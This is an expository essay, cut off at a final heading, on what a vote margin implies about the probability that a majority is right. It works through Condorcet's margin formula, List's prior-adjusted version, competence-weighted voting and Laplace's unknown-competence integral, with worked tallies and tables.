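# What a vote margin implies about the probability that the majority is right

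## The question and the jury model

When a group votes on a question that has a right answer, the vote count is evidence about what that answer is. If a jury splits 11–1 for guilt, someone who never entered the courtroom has some reason to think the defendant guilty. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, used probability to give a first answer to how strong that reason is in an essay of 1785. Few people read the essay after his death until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958. Its modern descendants are called jury theorems, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), they are used in economics, political science, philosophy and computer science. The same mathematics also applies to committees, electorates, panels of experts, and a series of medical tests on one patient.

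In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (2004), the philosopher Christian List compares two guilty verdicts, one from a jury of 12 that votes 12–0 and one from a jury of 1,000 that votes 507–493. The jurors are all equally reliable and judge independently, and guilt was equally probable in the two cases before anyone voted. On Condorcet's model, the 507–493 verdict is more likely to be right, because it has a lead of 14 votes and the unanimous verdict has a lead of only 12. This holds even though only 50.7% of the large jury voted for guilt, compared with 100% of the small one.

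A third tally is a referendum that ends 5.2 million to 4.8 million. The winning side has 52% of the vote, only slightly more than the large jury's majority, but leads by 400,000 votes. The 12–0 verdict is the most trustworthy of the three if we judge by percentage and the least if we judge by lead. Each model that Condorcet and his successors built gives a figure for all three tallies, which serve as test cases from here on.

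### The terms

The proposition is the claim that the group votes on, for instance "the defendant is guilty" or "these two drugs interact". It is either true or false, and the voters do not know which. The tally is written h–k, where h is the number of votes for the majority side, k is the number for the minority, and n = h + k is the total. The margin, m = h − k, is the majority's lead, and the vote share, f, is the fraction of all votes that one side received. For 507–493, the margin is 14 and the majority's share is 0.507.

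Competence, p, is the probability that a voter votes for the right answer to the question. A voter with p = 0.7 votes "true" 70% of the time when the proposition is true and "false" 70% of the time when it is false. List calls the assumption that p is the same in both cases symmetrical competence. It is a strong assumption, because innocence may be easier to detect than guilt, or the reverse. Competence also depends on both the person and the type of question. Someone who is usually right about guilt and innocence may usually be wrong when a witness lies convincingly.

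The prior, r, is the probability that the proposition is true before anyone sees the tally. List suggests that for a criminal charge, it might be the low probability that a randomly chosen member of the population committed the crime. The posterior is the probability that the proposition is true once the tally is known.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 gives odds of 1 to 4, and 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

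The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a proposition is true, divided by its probability if the proposition is false. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of MIT course notes, describes a screening test that is positive for 99% of people with a disease and 2% of people without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99/0.02, or about 50.

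Independence, the term most open to misreading, means that once the right answer is fixed, knowing how one voter voted gives no further information about how another voted. The votes can still look related to someone who does not know the answer. Orloff and Bloom show the difference with a drawer of five dice, which have 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone draws a die at random and rolls it twice. For any particular die, the two rolls are independent. But a 7 on the first roll rules out the two smallest dice, and so raises the chance of an 11 on the second roll from about 2.7% to about 3.7%. Similarly, with an even prior and voters who are right 70% of the time, the first voter has a 50% chance of voting "true", but after one "true" vote the next voter has a 58% chance of voting "true". The chance rises only because the first vote makes the proposition more likely to be true.

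### One vote, by Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule is the theorem of probability by which evidence changes a prior into a posterior. In terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

In the screening example, 0.5% of the population has the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 199. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of about 1 to 4, so a person who tests positive on this rather good test has only about a 20% chance of being ill.

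A vote can take the place of the test. Suppose the prior for a proposition is 0.2, and one voter with competence 0.7 votes "true". That vote has a probability of 0.7 if the proposition is true and 0.3 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 7/12, or a probability of 7/19, about 0.37. The proposition is still more likely false than true, even though a voter who is right 70% of the time endorsed it. If she had voted "false", the likelihood ratio would have been 3/7 and the posterior about 0.10. Competence equals the posterior only when the prior is one half. People who say "she's right 70% of the time, so there's a 70% chance" are unknowingly assuming an even prior.

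A second voter with the same competence also votes "true". If the two votes are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, the odds become 7/3 × 7/12 = 49/36, and the probability rises to about 0.58. If the second voter merely copied the first, his vote would match hers in either state, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.37. The whole effect of a large tally comes from repeating this multiplication, which is why correlation between voters matters so much.

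### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's best-known result is that if voters are independent and share a competence p above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (for odd numbers, so that there are no ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows. With three voters and p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, compared with 0.7 for a single voter. With thirteen such voters, the probability is 0.938.

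The reason is the law of large numbers. If voters are independent and each is right with probability p, the proportion of right votes in a large group is likely to be close to p. The majority of a large enough group is therefore almost certainly right if p is above one half, and almost certainly wrong if p is even slightly below it.

Few writers on the subject take literally the limiting result that huge groups become infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects it, and suggests that a jury theorem with that conclusion might count as an argument against its own premises. The most doubtful premise is that votes are independent. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the evidence they share can still mislead all of them at once.

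### Before the vote and after it

The probabilities 0.784 and 0.938 can be calculated before any vote takes place. They are the right figures for someone designing a procedure who wants to know how often a panel of three or of thirteen will be right. List calls this the "global" perspective. A judge with a verdict in hand, or a doctor with a set of test results, has what he calls the "local" perspective. Each knows the count and wants to know how likely the proposition is to be true given that count.

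Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe a user who asks 14 independent advisers a yes-or-no question. Each adviser is right 70% of the time. Before the answers come in, the probability that the majority will be right is 0.938, with ties settled by a fair coin. If the advisers then split 8–6, the probability that the eight are right is 0.845.

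Nothing has gone wrong between the two figures. Eight votes for an answer and six against it leave a net lead of two, the likelihood ratio is (7/3)² = 49/9, and with an even prior the posterior is 49/58. The 0.938 is an average over all the tallies that the panel might have produced, each weighted by its chance of occurring:

| Tally | Chance that 14 advisers produce it | Probability that the majority is right, once the tally is known |
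|---|---|---|
| 7–7 | 6.2% | 0.500 (coin toss) |
| 8–6 | 14.9% | 0.845 |
| 9–5 | 20.3% | 0.967 |
| 10–4 | 23.0% | 0.994 |
| 11–3 | 19.5% | 0.999 |
| 12–2 or wider | 16.1% | above 0.999 |

The figure of 0.938 is too high after an 8–6 split and too low after an 11–3 split, so a user who keeps quoting it ignores the margin, the most useful thing she has learned. Sasahara and colleagues make the point about narrow votes in defence of users who trust a panel less after one. On the model, this lower trust can be the right response, though designers of AI systems might mistake it for irrational distrust of a good aggregate.

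The same paper warns against the opposite mistake of treating any disagreement as a sign of trouble, because competent, independent voters normally produce some dissent. Among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right (above 99.999%), yet at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases.

Suppose an observer hears that the majority of a panel said "true" but doesn't hear the count, as when a newspaper reports a ruling without saying how the judges divided. List shows that, for an odd number of voters and an even prior, her posterior equals the before-vote figure, which is 0.938 for 13 advisers. The two questions have different answers only because the count gives information that the result alone does not.

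Specialists also confuse the two questions. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, consider voters who are each right 51% of the time, and put the chance that a majority of them will choose the right option at about 69% for 1,000 voters and 99.97% for 10,000. The binomial distribution gives about 74% and 98%. Their figures are almost exactly the answers to the other question, the probability that a majority is right once it has won 51% of the vote, by 510–490 or by 5,100–4,900. The error matters little to their argument, which needs only that large electorates come close to certainty. It would matter much more to someone deciding whether to act on a particular 510–490 vote.

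The probability also depends on the prior. It is 0.845 if the question is whether the majority is right, whichever side that turns out to be, or if the observer began with no view either way. If the eight advisers endorsed a proposition to which she had given a probability of 0.2, the posterior odds are 49/9 × 1/4, and her posterior probability is about 0.58. List's paper corrects Condorcet on this point, since Condorcet's formula for a known tally omits the prior and is valid only when the prior is one half.

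### What the question presupposes

Asking how likely a majority is to be right assumes that there is a correct answer and that the vote did not create it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, whatever makes an answer correct must not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how the votes are counted. A vote among logicians on whether an argument is valid clearly meets this requirement. So does a vote among climate scientists on a forecast for 2100, even though nobody can check the answer yet. Votes on matters of taste probably don't.

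Moral and political questions are the disputed cases. Sasahara and colleagues exclude questions about the fairness of a policy from their framework because such questions are typically normative and have no settled answer. The encyclopedia entry is more permissive, arguing that even a moral truth constructed by a society would do, provided it was constructed before the vote. Crooked Timber's *Ask the audience or Condorcet goes to Washington* (2004), a blog post from the Bush–Kerry campaign, applied the jury theorem to the presidential election by assuming that which man would make the better president is a matter of fact, though its author admitted that his saner instincts were against this assumption. Often the existence of a fact is not really in doubt, but the question is vague. "Who should be president?" might mean who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens'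 preferences, and a tally cannot be evidence for an answer until someone has settled which meaning is intended.

The votes must also reflect the voters' judgments about whether the proposition is true. When people vote for their own interests, a tally of 5.2 million to 4.8 million may accurately count who stands to gain, but it is weak evidence about anything else. Votes on actions also depend on how voters weigh the possible outcomes. Two engineers may agree that a dam has a 90% chance of holding, but one votes to fill the reservoir and the other votes against it because they differ over how bad a collapse would be. Their votes cancel even though their judgments about the dam are identical. The jury model applies directly to votes on propositions, such as "the dam will hold," where the engineers' votes would have shown their agreement.

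## Condorcet's formula: why the margin counts and the proportion does not

Condorcet's essay of 1785 contains a formula for the probability that a majority is right when the observer knows the count:

probability that the majority is right = p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

Here p is the competence that all the voters share and m is the margin. Neither the number of voters nor the majority's share of the vote appears in the formula, so a 2–0 vote, an 8–6 vote and a 501–499 vote all get the same probability.

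### How opposed votes cancel

Suppose five voters, each right 60% of the time, split 3–2 for "true". If the proposition is true, three were right and two were wrong, and the probability of this particular pattern of votes was 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.03456. If the proposition is false, two were right and three were wrong, and the probability of the same pattern was 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.02304. The likelihood ratio is 0.03456/0.02304 = 1.5.

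Both products contain the factor 0.6² × 0.4², which comes from the two "false" votes and two of the "true" votes. Dividing one product by the other cancels this factor and leaves 0.6/0.4, the likelihood ratio of a single "true" vote. With an even prior, the 3–2 verdict therefore has a 0.6 probability of being right, the same as the verdict of any one of the five voters alone.

The general case works the same way. A "true" vote multiplies the odds of the proposition by p/(1 − p), and a "false" vote multiplies them by (1 − p)/p. These factors multiply to 1, so a pair of opposed votes leaves the odds unchanged. In a tally of h–k, k such pairs cancel, leaving m = h − k votes for the majority's side. This margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by (p/(1 − p))^m. With an even prior, the posterior odds are p^m to (1 − p)^m, and converting them to a probability gives Condorcet's formula.

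An observer usually knows the count but not who voted which way, and so must allow for every arrangement of votes that could have produced it. Three "true" votes can fall among five voters in ten ways whether the proposition is true or false, so the ten cancels too. The number of arrangements for a 507–493 split has 300 digits, and it cancels in the same way.

### Adding the prior

List's general version, which follows from Bayes's rule, restores the prior that Condorcet left out. If r is the prior probability of the answer that the majority chose, then

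posterior = r p^m / (r p^m + (1 − r)(1 − p)^m)

Setting r to one half gives back Condorcet's formula. For any fixed prior, the tally still affects the posterior only through m.

List also checks whether the margin matters only under one way of measuring evidence. A reader may care less about the posterior than about how strongly the vote supports the majority's answer, whatever anyone believed beforehand. The likelihood ratio is one measure of that support, preferred by several philosophers who study confirmation, and List's companion theorem shows that it equals (p/(1 − p))^m. Two other measures, the posterior minus the prior and the posterior divided by the prior, also depend on the tally only through the margin when the prior is fixed. The margin loses its special role under a measure that compares the probability of the proposition given this tally with its probability given that this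 tally did not occur. List sets that result aside, citing the philosopher Branden Fitelson's argument that the measure is a poor account of support.

### The three tallies

If every voter is right 55% of the time, each vote in the majority's margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A margin of 12 votes multiplies the odds by 11.1, and a margin of 14 multiplies them by 16.6. With an even prior, a unanimous jury of 12 is right with probability 0.917, and a jury of 1,000 that splits 507–493 is right with probability 0.943. In the large jury, 493 votes on each side cancel out, which leaves the equivalent of a 14–0 verdict.

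A different competence changes these figures a great deal but never their order. At p = 0.51 the probabilities are 0.618 and 0.636, and at p = 0.7 both are above 0.9999. The prior matters as well:

| Prior for the majority's answer | After 12–0 | After 507–493 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.735 | 0.806 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.943 |
| 0.75 | 0.971 | 0.980 |

The priors in the table can be converted into votes. When each voter is right 55% of the time, a prior of 0.2 weighs against the proposition about as much as seven "false" votes, since the prior odds against it are 4 to 1 and (0.55/0.45)^7 is about 4. A unanimous "true" verdict from 12 such jurors then makes the proposition about as probable as a lead of five would with an even prior. A prior of 0.001 is equivalent to about 34 "false" votes, far more than either jury's lead can offset. In a criminal trial, the prior should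 exclude the evidence the jurors heard in court, because their votes already reflect it and including it would count it twice.

If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, a 507–493 vote is stronger evidence that the majority is right than a 12–0 vote. Bayes's rule uses only the ratio between the chance of the tally if the majority is right and its chance if the majority is wrong. For 507–493, those chances are about 6 in 10,000 and 4 in 100,000, a ratio of 16.6. For 12–0, they are about 8 in 10,000 and 7 in 100,000, a ratio of 11.1. Many people's first reaction is that 507–493 is the weaker verdict, partly because they confuse how surprising a tally is with which way it points. A 507–493 split is surprising because a thousand such voters should produce about 550 right votes, but it would be even more surprising if the majority were wrong.

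A better version of the objection is that a near-even split suggests the question was hard, and so the voters were less reliable on it than usual. The formula cannot account for this because it treats p as already known. Laplace made a different calculation that drops this assumption.

Condorcet's translators McLean and Hewitt, in a passage that List quotes, report that in most of his later work he described majorities by their margin, writing of "a majority of 8" and not of a two-thirds majority. In his model, if voters are right 55% of the time and the prior is even, a majority of 8 is right with probability 0.833, whether the vote was 10–2 or 504–496. A two-thirds majority is right with probability 0.691 if the vote was 8–4, but 0.9997 if it was 80–40.

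### What the referendum figure puts in doubt

With p = 0.55 and the referendum's margin of 400,000, the formula gives odds of about 10^34,860 to 1 that the majority is right. The prior makes no practical difference, since even a prior probability of one in a trillion would lower the exponent only to 34,848.

This figure is not believable for any referendum, so the model must be wrong in some way for such cases. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) lists five assumptions behind Condorcet's theorem: the votes are independent, the voters are equally competent, the group decides by simple majority, exactly one of two alternatives is correct, and the prior is even. The formula for a known count does not need the simple-majority rule, because the votes are evidence whatever the group does with them. List's version does not need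 the even prior either. If exactly one of two answers is right, the argument for the margin has four premises: independence, equal competence, symmetrical competence and known competence (the observer knows p and knows that it is above one half).

If the votes are independent, the observer can multiply their likelihood ratios. If the voters are also equally competent, and as likely to be right whichever answer is correct, each vote for one answer exactly cancels a vote for the other. List shows that without this symmetry the opposed votes don't fully cancel, so the size of the group also matters. If the voters' competence is known and better than chance, the observer can calculate how strongly the surplus votes support the majority's answer.

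The referendum count is evidence against these premises with p = 0.55. Ten million independent voters, each right 55% of the time, would cast about 5.5 million correct votes, and chance would typically move that total by only about 1,600. If the majority is right, its 5.2 million votes are 300,000 fewer than the model predicts, which is about 190 times the typical deviation. If the majority is wrong, the model predicts about 4.5 million votes for it, 700,000 fewer than it received. The odds of 10^34,860 compare these two cases, but under the model the count is practically impossible in either one.

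Unequal competence does not explain the discrepancy. If voters were independent and their competences varied around an average of 55%, the number of correct votes would vary around 5.5 million no more than before, because for a given average, the chance variation in the total is greatest when everyone has the same competence.

Changing the value of p does not help much either. A competence of 0.52 fits the count and gives odds of about 10^13,905 to 1 that the majority is right. But 0.48 fits the count just as well if the majority is wrong. Anyone who chooses 0.52 over 0.48 is assuming that voters do better than chance on this question, which in a two-way vote of this size is nearly the same as assuming that the majority is right. If the observer is certain that p is above one half, the formula gives near-certainty even for tiny advantages. At p = 0.50001, the odds in favour of the majority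 are still nearly 9 million to 1.

So the referendum figure mainly casts doubt on two premises: that the observer knows the voters are better than chance, and that their votes are independent. In practice, these doubts are closely connected, because the most likely reason for millions of people to be slightly worse than chance on a question is that something they share misled them, such as a false report that many of them read. Their errors would then come from one source, so 400,000 surplus votes would not be 400,000 separate pieces of evidence. A general lean towards one answer, whichever answer is right, could also produce a 52% vote, and it would break the symmetry premise.

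The same test raises a milder doubt about the jury of 1,000. Independent jurors who are right 55% of the time would cast 507 or fewer right votes only about once in 300 trials. The figure of 0.943 is therefore appropriate only if the observer has strong independent evidence that p is 0.55, such as a long record of past verdicts.

### When voters differ in competence

Equal competence is the easiest premise to drop, because multiplying likelihood ratios still works. Each voter has her own ratio, p/(1 − p), where p is her probability of being right. If a voter who is right 90% of the time votes "true" and one who is right 60% of the time votes "false", the odds of "true" are multiplied by 9 and divided by 1.5, a net factor of 6, so the two votes no longer cancel.

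Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each voter gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that she is right. The evidence for "true" is the total weight of the "true" voters minus the total weight of the "false" voters:

| Competence | Likelihood ratio of one vote | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
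| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

A voter's weight rises steeply as their accuracy approaches 100%. A voter who is right 90% of the time has as much weight as 5.4 voters who are right 60% of the time. A voter who is right half the time has zero weight, and one who is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote for an answer is evidence against it.

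When everyone has the same competence, every vote has the same weight and the total is m × log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of List's likelihood ratio. In *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) derive this form for teachers of machine learning, a field in which a standard technique is to combine many weak classifiers (programs that sort cases into classes) by letting them vote. They write each vote as +1 or −1, so the votes add up to the margin.

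The economists Nitzan and Paroush published the rule for unequal voters in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman state it as a theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). If votes are independent and the prior is even, a group is most likely to choose the right answer if it weights each member's vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that member's probability of being right, and follows the side with the greater total weight. Shapley had proved this in 1979, and he and Grofman later learned that it was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. An uneven prior leaves the voters' weights unchanged, but the side it disfavours needs a larger total weight to win.

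Nitzan and Paroush's opening example is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. Suppose their competences are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 respectively, as in one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, and they vote on whether a new product will sell. The production and marketing heads say it will, and the personnel head says it won't. The likelihood ratio for "it will sell" is 0.55/0.45 × 0.60/0.40 × 0.30/0.70 = 11/14. With an even prior, the majority is right with probability 11/25, or 0.44, so the dissenter is more likely to be right.

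The count would have been 2–1 whichever of the three had dissented, but the probability that the majority is right depends on who dissented. It is 0.655 if the marketing head is outvoted and 0.741 if the production head is. Putting the average competence, 0.617, into Condorcet's formula gives 0.617 in all three cases, because the formula gives a margin of one the same probability as a single vote.

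In this firm the personnel head outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to do whatever she says. Shapley and Grofman point out that if the weakest member's competence rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the best rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. The weights change smoothly as competence rises, but the best rule switches at a threshold. When the two weaker members both disagree with the strongest, this improvement raises the probability that the pair is right from 0.44 to 0.544, and the best rule changes when that probability passes one half.

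In their more extreme example, two members of a five-member group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. If the three weaker members outvote the two stronger ones, the likelihood ratio for the majority is 1.5³/9² = 1/24, so the majority is right with probability 0.04.

Before any vote, a simple majority of this group is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than always following one of the two strong members (0.900). Weighted voting does better than both, at 0.927. Under weighted voting, the group follows its two best members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they disagree. The two best members' opposing votes cancel because they are equally competent, as in Condorcet's formula.

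Quite inaccurate weights can also lead to the right decision. Shapley and Grofman show that weights of 0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 produce the same winner as the correct ones in every possible vote of this group, and so do weights of 0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. But calculating the probability that the winner is right requires more accurate weights. The figure of 0.04 comes from the true odds, and reading either set of rough weights as log-odds would give a different number.

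### When the ballot is secret

All of these calculations require knowing who voted which way. Suppose the five-member group votes by secret ballot and announces only a 3–2 result. The majority is right if exactly three members were right and wrong if exactly two were. Those events have probabilities of 0.313 and 0.108, so with an even prior the majority is right with probability 0.744. If the group then reveals that the three weaker members formed the majority, the probability falls to 0.04, although the count has not changed.

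For an anonymous count, the voters' average competence is often a good substitute for each voter's own. The average in this group is 0.72, and Condorcet's formula with p = 0.72 gives 0.72, close to the correct 0.744. In the firm, the formula with the average gives 0.617, compared with the exact answer of 0.618 for a secret ballot. The formula with the average is exact if the voters are independent draws from a large population and the observer knows the population's average competence but nothing about individuals, because each vote is then right with that average probability.

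The average can still mislead in a small group with extreme members. Owen and colleagues describe a group of three in which one member is always right and the other two are right 28% of the time. Their average competence is 0.52, but their majority is right with probability only 0.482. If instead two members are right 72% of the time and one is always wrong, the average is 0.48 and the majority is right with probability 0.518. These anomalies disappear in large groups of independent voters, where the majority is almost certain to be right if the average is above one half and wrong if it is below. But if the average is exactly one half, even a very large group's majority can have any probability of being right between about 0.39 and 0.61, depending on how competence is distributed among the members.

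## When the voters' competence is unknown: Laplace's answer

Condorcet's formula requires a value for p, which someone who has only the vote count doesn't know. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Sur l'application du calcul des probabilités à la philosophie naturelle* (1816), tried to infer it from the vote itself. He imagined a court of 1,001 judges that splits 501–500. Such a close split would be very unlikely if each judge had a good chance of being right, so p is probably only just above one half. If all 1,001 judges agree, the proof must be strong and p must be close to 1, unless some shared passion or prejudice has misled them all.

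A 501–500 split is about 150 times as probable when the judges are guessing as when each is right 55% of the time.

Laplace had followed Condorcet in an earlier chapter of his treatise on probability, *De la probabilité des témoignages*. He treated judges there like witnesses who are all equally truthful, so that opposed votes cancel and only the surplus counts. By 1816 he thought the comparison misleading. A witness's truthfulness does not depend on what he testifies to, but honest judges may disagree because the case is obscure, and their chance of being right varies from case to case.

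### Averaging over competence

Laplace lets p lie anywhere from 1/2 to 1 and treats every value in that range as equally probable before the vote. He also takes an even prior. For any one value of p, the chance of a particular pattern of h votes against k is p^h (1 − p)^k if the majority is right and (1 − p)^h p^k if it is wrong. He adds up each expression over all the values of p from 1/2 to 1. The probability that the majority is right is the total for "right" divided by the sum of the two totals. Writing 1 − p for p turns the total for "wrong" into the integral of p^h (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1/2, so together the totals cover the whole range from 0 to 1:

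probability that the majority is right = ∫ p^h (1 − p)^k dp from 1/2 to 1, divided by ∫ p^h (1 − p)^k dp from 0 to 1

Laplace's integral weights each competence p in proportion to how probable it makes the observed tally. For a 507–493 vote, it gives a probability of 0.67 that the majority is right, whereas a plain average of Condorcet's formula over all values of p from 1/2 to 1 gives 0.975. The integral is lower because the tally almost rules out the competences that make the plain average so high. Before the vote, p had a 90% chance of being above 0.55, and after it the chance is about 0.3%.

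### Counting heads

The integral simplifies, so the probability that the majority is wrong equals the chance of getting at least h + 1 heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

To see why, scatter n + 1 points at random between 0 and 1 and take the (h + 1)th from the left. Its probability density at p is proportional to p^h (1 − p)^k, because h of the other points must fall to its left and the remaining k to its right. The chance that it lies below 1/2 is the integral of this expression from 0 to 1/2 divided by its integral from 0 to 1, which is Laplace's probability of error. The point lies below 1/2 exactly when at least h + 1 of the n + 1 points do, and each has an even chance of landing there, like a coin landing heads.

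In the special tribunals of Laplace's France, five votes out of eight were enough to convict. The probability that a 5–3 verdict is wrong equals the chance of at least six heads in nine tosses. This happens in 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 130 of the 512 possible sequences, so the probability is 65/256, a little over a quarter, which Laplace called frightening. For a 7–5 verdict, it is the chance of at least eight heads in thirteen tosses, which is 2,380/8,192, or 0.29. For 12–0, all thirteen tosses must be heads, so the probability is 1/8,192. The figures for 5–3 and 12–0 match the ones Laplace printed, as do 1,093/8,192 for 8–4 and about 1/22 for 9–3, but he left out 7–5.

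The table compares his probabilities of error for a jury of 12 with those from Condorcet's formula, for two fixed values of p:

| Verdict | Laplace | Condorcet, p = 0.55 | Condorcet, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–5 | 0.291 | 0.401 | 0.100 |
| 8–4 | 0.133 | 0.309 | 0.012 |
| 9–3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| 10–2 | 0.011 | 0.167 | 0.0002 |
| 12–0 | 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.000002 |

Laplace's figures fall faster than those for jurors who are right 55% of the time, because a wider majority both adds surplus votes and makes each vote look more reliable.

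His main target was the English House of Lords, which convicted by a majority of 12 however many peers voted. Some people thought this as safe as a unanimous English jury, since the opposing votes would cancel out and leave twelve. Laplace compared votes of 12–0 and 112–100. His formula gives a probability of error of 1/8,192 for the jury and about 1/5 for the 212 peers. The risk of error therefore rises with the size of the court if the required margin is fixed, but falls if the required proportion is fixed. For example, a two-thirds majority is wrong with probability 0.23 when the vote is 4–2 and 0.13 when it is 8–4.

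He also applied the idea to an article of the French criminal code. When a jury convicted by 7–5, the five judges of the court voted too, and the accused went free only if the two groups together had a majority for acquittal. If three of the five judges sided with the jury's minority, the combined vote was 9–8 for guilt, and the conviction stood. Laplace found this shocking. By his formula, the probability of error rises from 0.29 for the jury alone to 0.41, because the lead shrinks from two votes to one while the number of voters grows from 12 to 17.

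### Why opposed votes no longer cancel

Nearly two centuries later, the philosophers Romeijn and Atkinson reached the same integral in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (2009), while criticising List's result about the margin. The journal version is *Learning juror competence* (2011).

They let jurors have one competence if the defendant is guilty and another if he is innocent, each equally likely to be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Only one of the two applies to any defendant, so the observer needs to track only the probability v that a juror votes "guilty". The defendant is guilty if v is above 1/2 and innocent if it is below. Before the vote, v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After the vote, the probability of guilt is the chance that v is above 1/2, which is again Laplace's integral.

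Their example compares a jury of 10 that votes 10–0 with a jury of 100 that votes 56–44. The larger jury has the larger margin, 12 votes against 10, but on their model its verdict is right with probability 0.884, compared with 0.9995 for the 10–0 verdict.

The argument that opposed votes cancel fails here, because an opposed pair is more probable if the majority is wrong. Suppose a tally leans towards guilt, and one more juror votes each way. If each juror votes for guilt with probability v, the chance of that pair is 2v(1 − v), which is greatest when v is 1/2. If the majority is wrong, v must be below 1/2, but probably only just below, since most votes so far were for guilt. If the majority is right, v may be well above 1/2. Each new pair therefore lowers the odds that the majority is right. With a lead of two, the probability of error is 0.125 at 2–0, 0.19 at 3–1, 0.25 at 5–3 and 0.30 at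 8–6. The panel of 14 advisers that split 8–6 was right with probability 0.845 when the user knew that each adviser was right 70% of the time. If she knows only that the advisers are better than chance, the probability is 0.70.

For large groups, a normal approximation gives both of their limiting results. The number of heads in n + 1 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of √(n + 1)/2, so the majority's count is m/√(n + 1) standard deviations above an even split. The probability that the majority is right is close to the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than that many standard deviations above its mean. If the margin stays fixed while the group grows, m/√(n + 1) shrinks to zero and the probability falls towards 1/2. A lead of 12 gives 0.79 at 112–100, 0.61 at 1,006–994 and 0.505 at 500,006–499,994. If the majority's share stays fixed above one half, m grows in proportion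 to n and the probability rises towards 1. It is 0.65 at 52–48, 0.90 at 520–480 and above 0.9999 at 5,200–4,800. Romeijn and Atkinson prove that the probability also tends to 1 if the lead grows as n^(1/2 + ε) for any ε > 0, even if the majority's share shrinks towards one half.

### Tallies that are too improbable

Their case against a fixed competence starts with the probability of such tallies. For a given p, the margin should be about n(2p − 1), and it should usually fall within two standard deviations of that, where one standard deviation is 2√(np(1 − p)). This gives a range of competences under which a given tally would be unremarkable. The range is 0.71 to 1 for 10–0 and 0.46 to 0.66 for 56–44. (Their printed ranges are narrower because their solution of the equation drops a factor of two.) The ranges don't overlap, so either at least one of the tallies was a very unlikely result or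 the jurors found one case easier than the other.

This does not refute List's theorem. An observer who is certain of p can ignore how improbable the tally was. But if she thinks p could have other values, the improbability matters, because the tally is much more probable under some of them.

Romeijn and Atkinson argue that this uses the vote only once, to update the distribution of v, and that the estimate of the jurors' competence and the judgment of the defendant both follow from the updated distribution. This is their reply to the objection that the vote is used twice, once for each answer.

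### The three tallies again

| Tally | Margin | Majority's share | Condorcet, p = 0.55 | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–0 | 12 | 100% | 0.917 | 0.9999 |
| 507–493 | 14 | 50.7% | 0.943 | 0.67 |
| 5.2 million–4.8 million | 400,000 | 52% | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

Laplace's formula, like most people's intuition, ranks the unanimous jury above the jury of 1,000. But it ranks the referendum first, even though the majority there is only 52%. That majority is 126 standard deviations above an even split, and the probability that it is wrong is about 1 in 10^3,478. This is much less extreme than the odds of 10^34,860 that came from p = 0.55, but no more believable. By the same formula, the majority in a referendum with ten million voters is right with probability 0.95 if it leads by only about 5,200 votes, or 50.03% to 49.97%.

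Laplace assumed that all values of p above 1/2 are equally probable and that values below 1/2 are impossible. Either assumption could be wrong, and his protégé Siméon-Denis Poisson attacked both in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle* (1835). Poisson granted that a juror's opinion generally leans towards the truth, but noted that infinitely many distributions of p are consistent with that. He also disliked that Laplace's formula gave the same answer for a 7–5 vote whatever class of people the jurors came from.

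The assumption that competence is spread evenly above 1/2 matters mostly for small groups. Suppose the observer instead thinks competences near 1/2 are more likely than high ones, as she would if she had started from the even spread and then seen four extra votes on each side. The error for 12–0 then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0036, about thirty times as much, while the error for 7–5 rises only from 0.29 to 0.33. The errors for 507–493 and for the referendum hardly change. Romeijn and Atkinson suggest a prior of this kind for anyone who suspects that a small jury was unanimous because of groupthink.

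### The one-half floor

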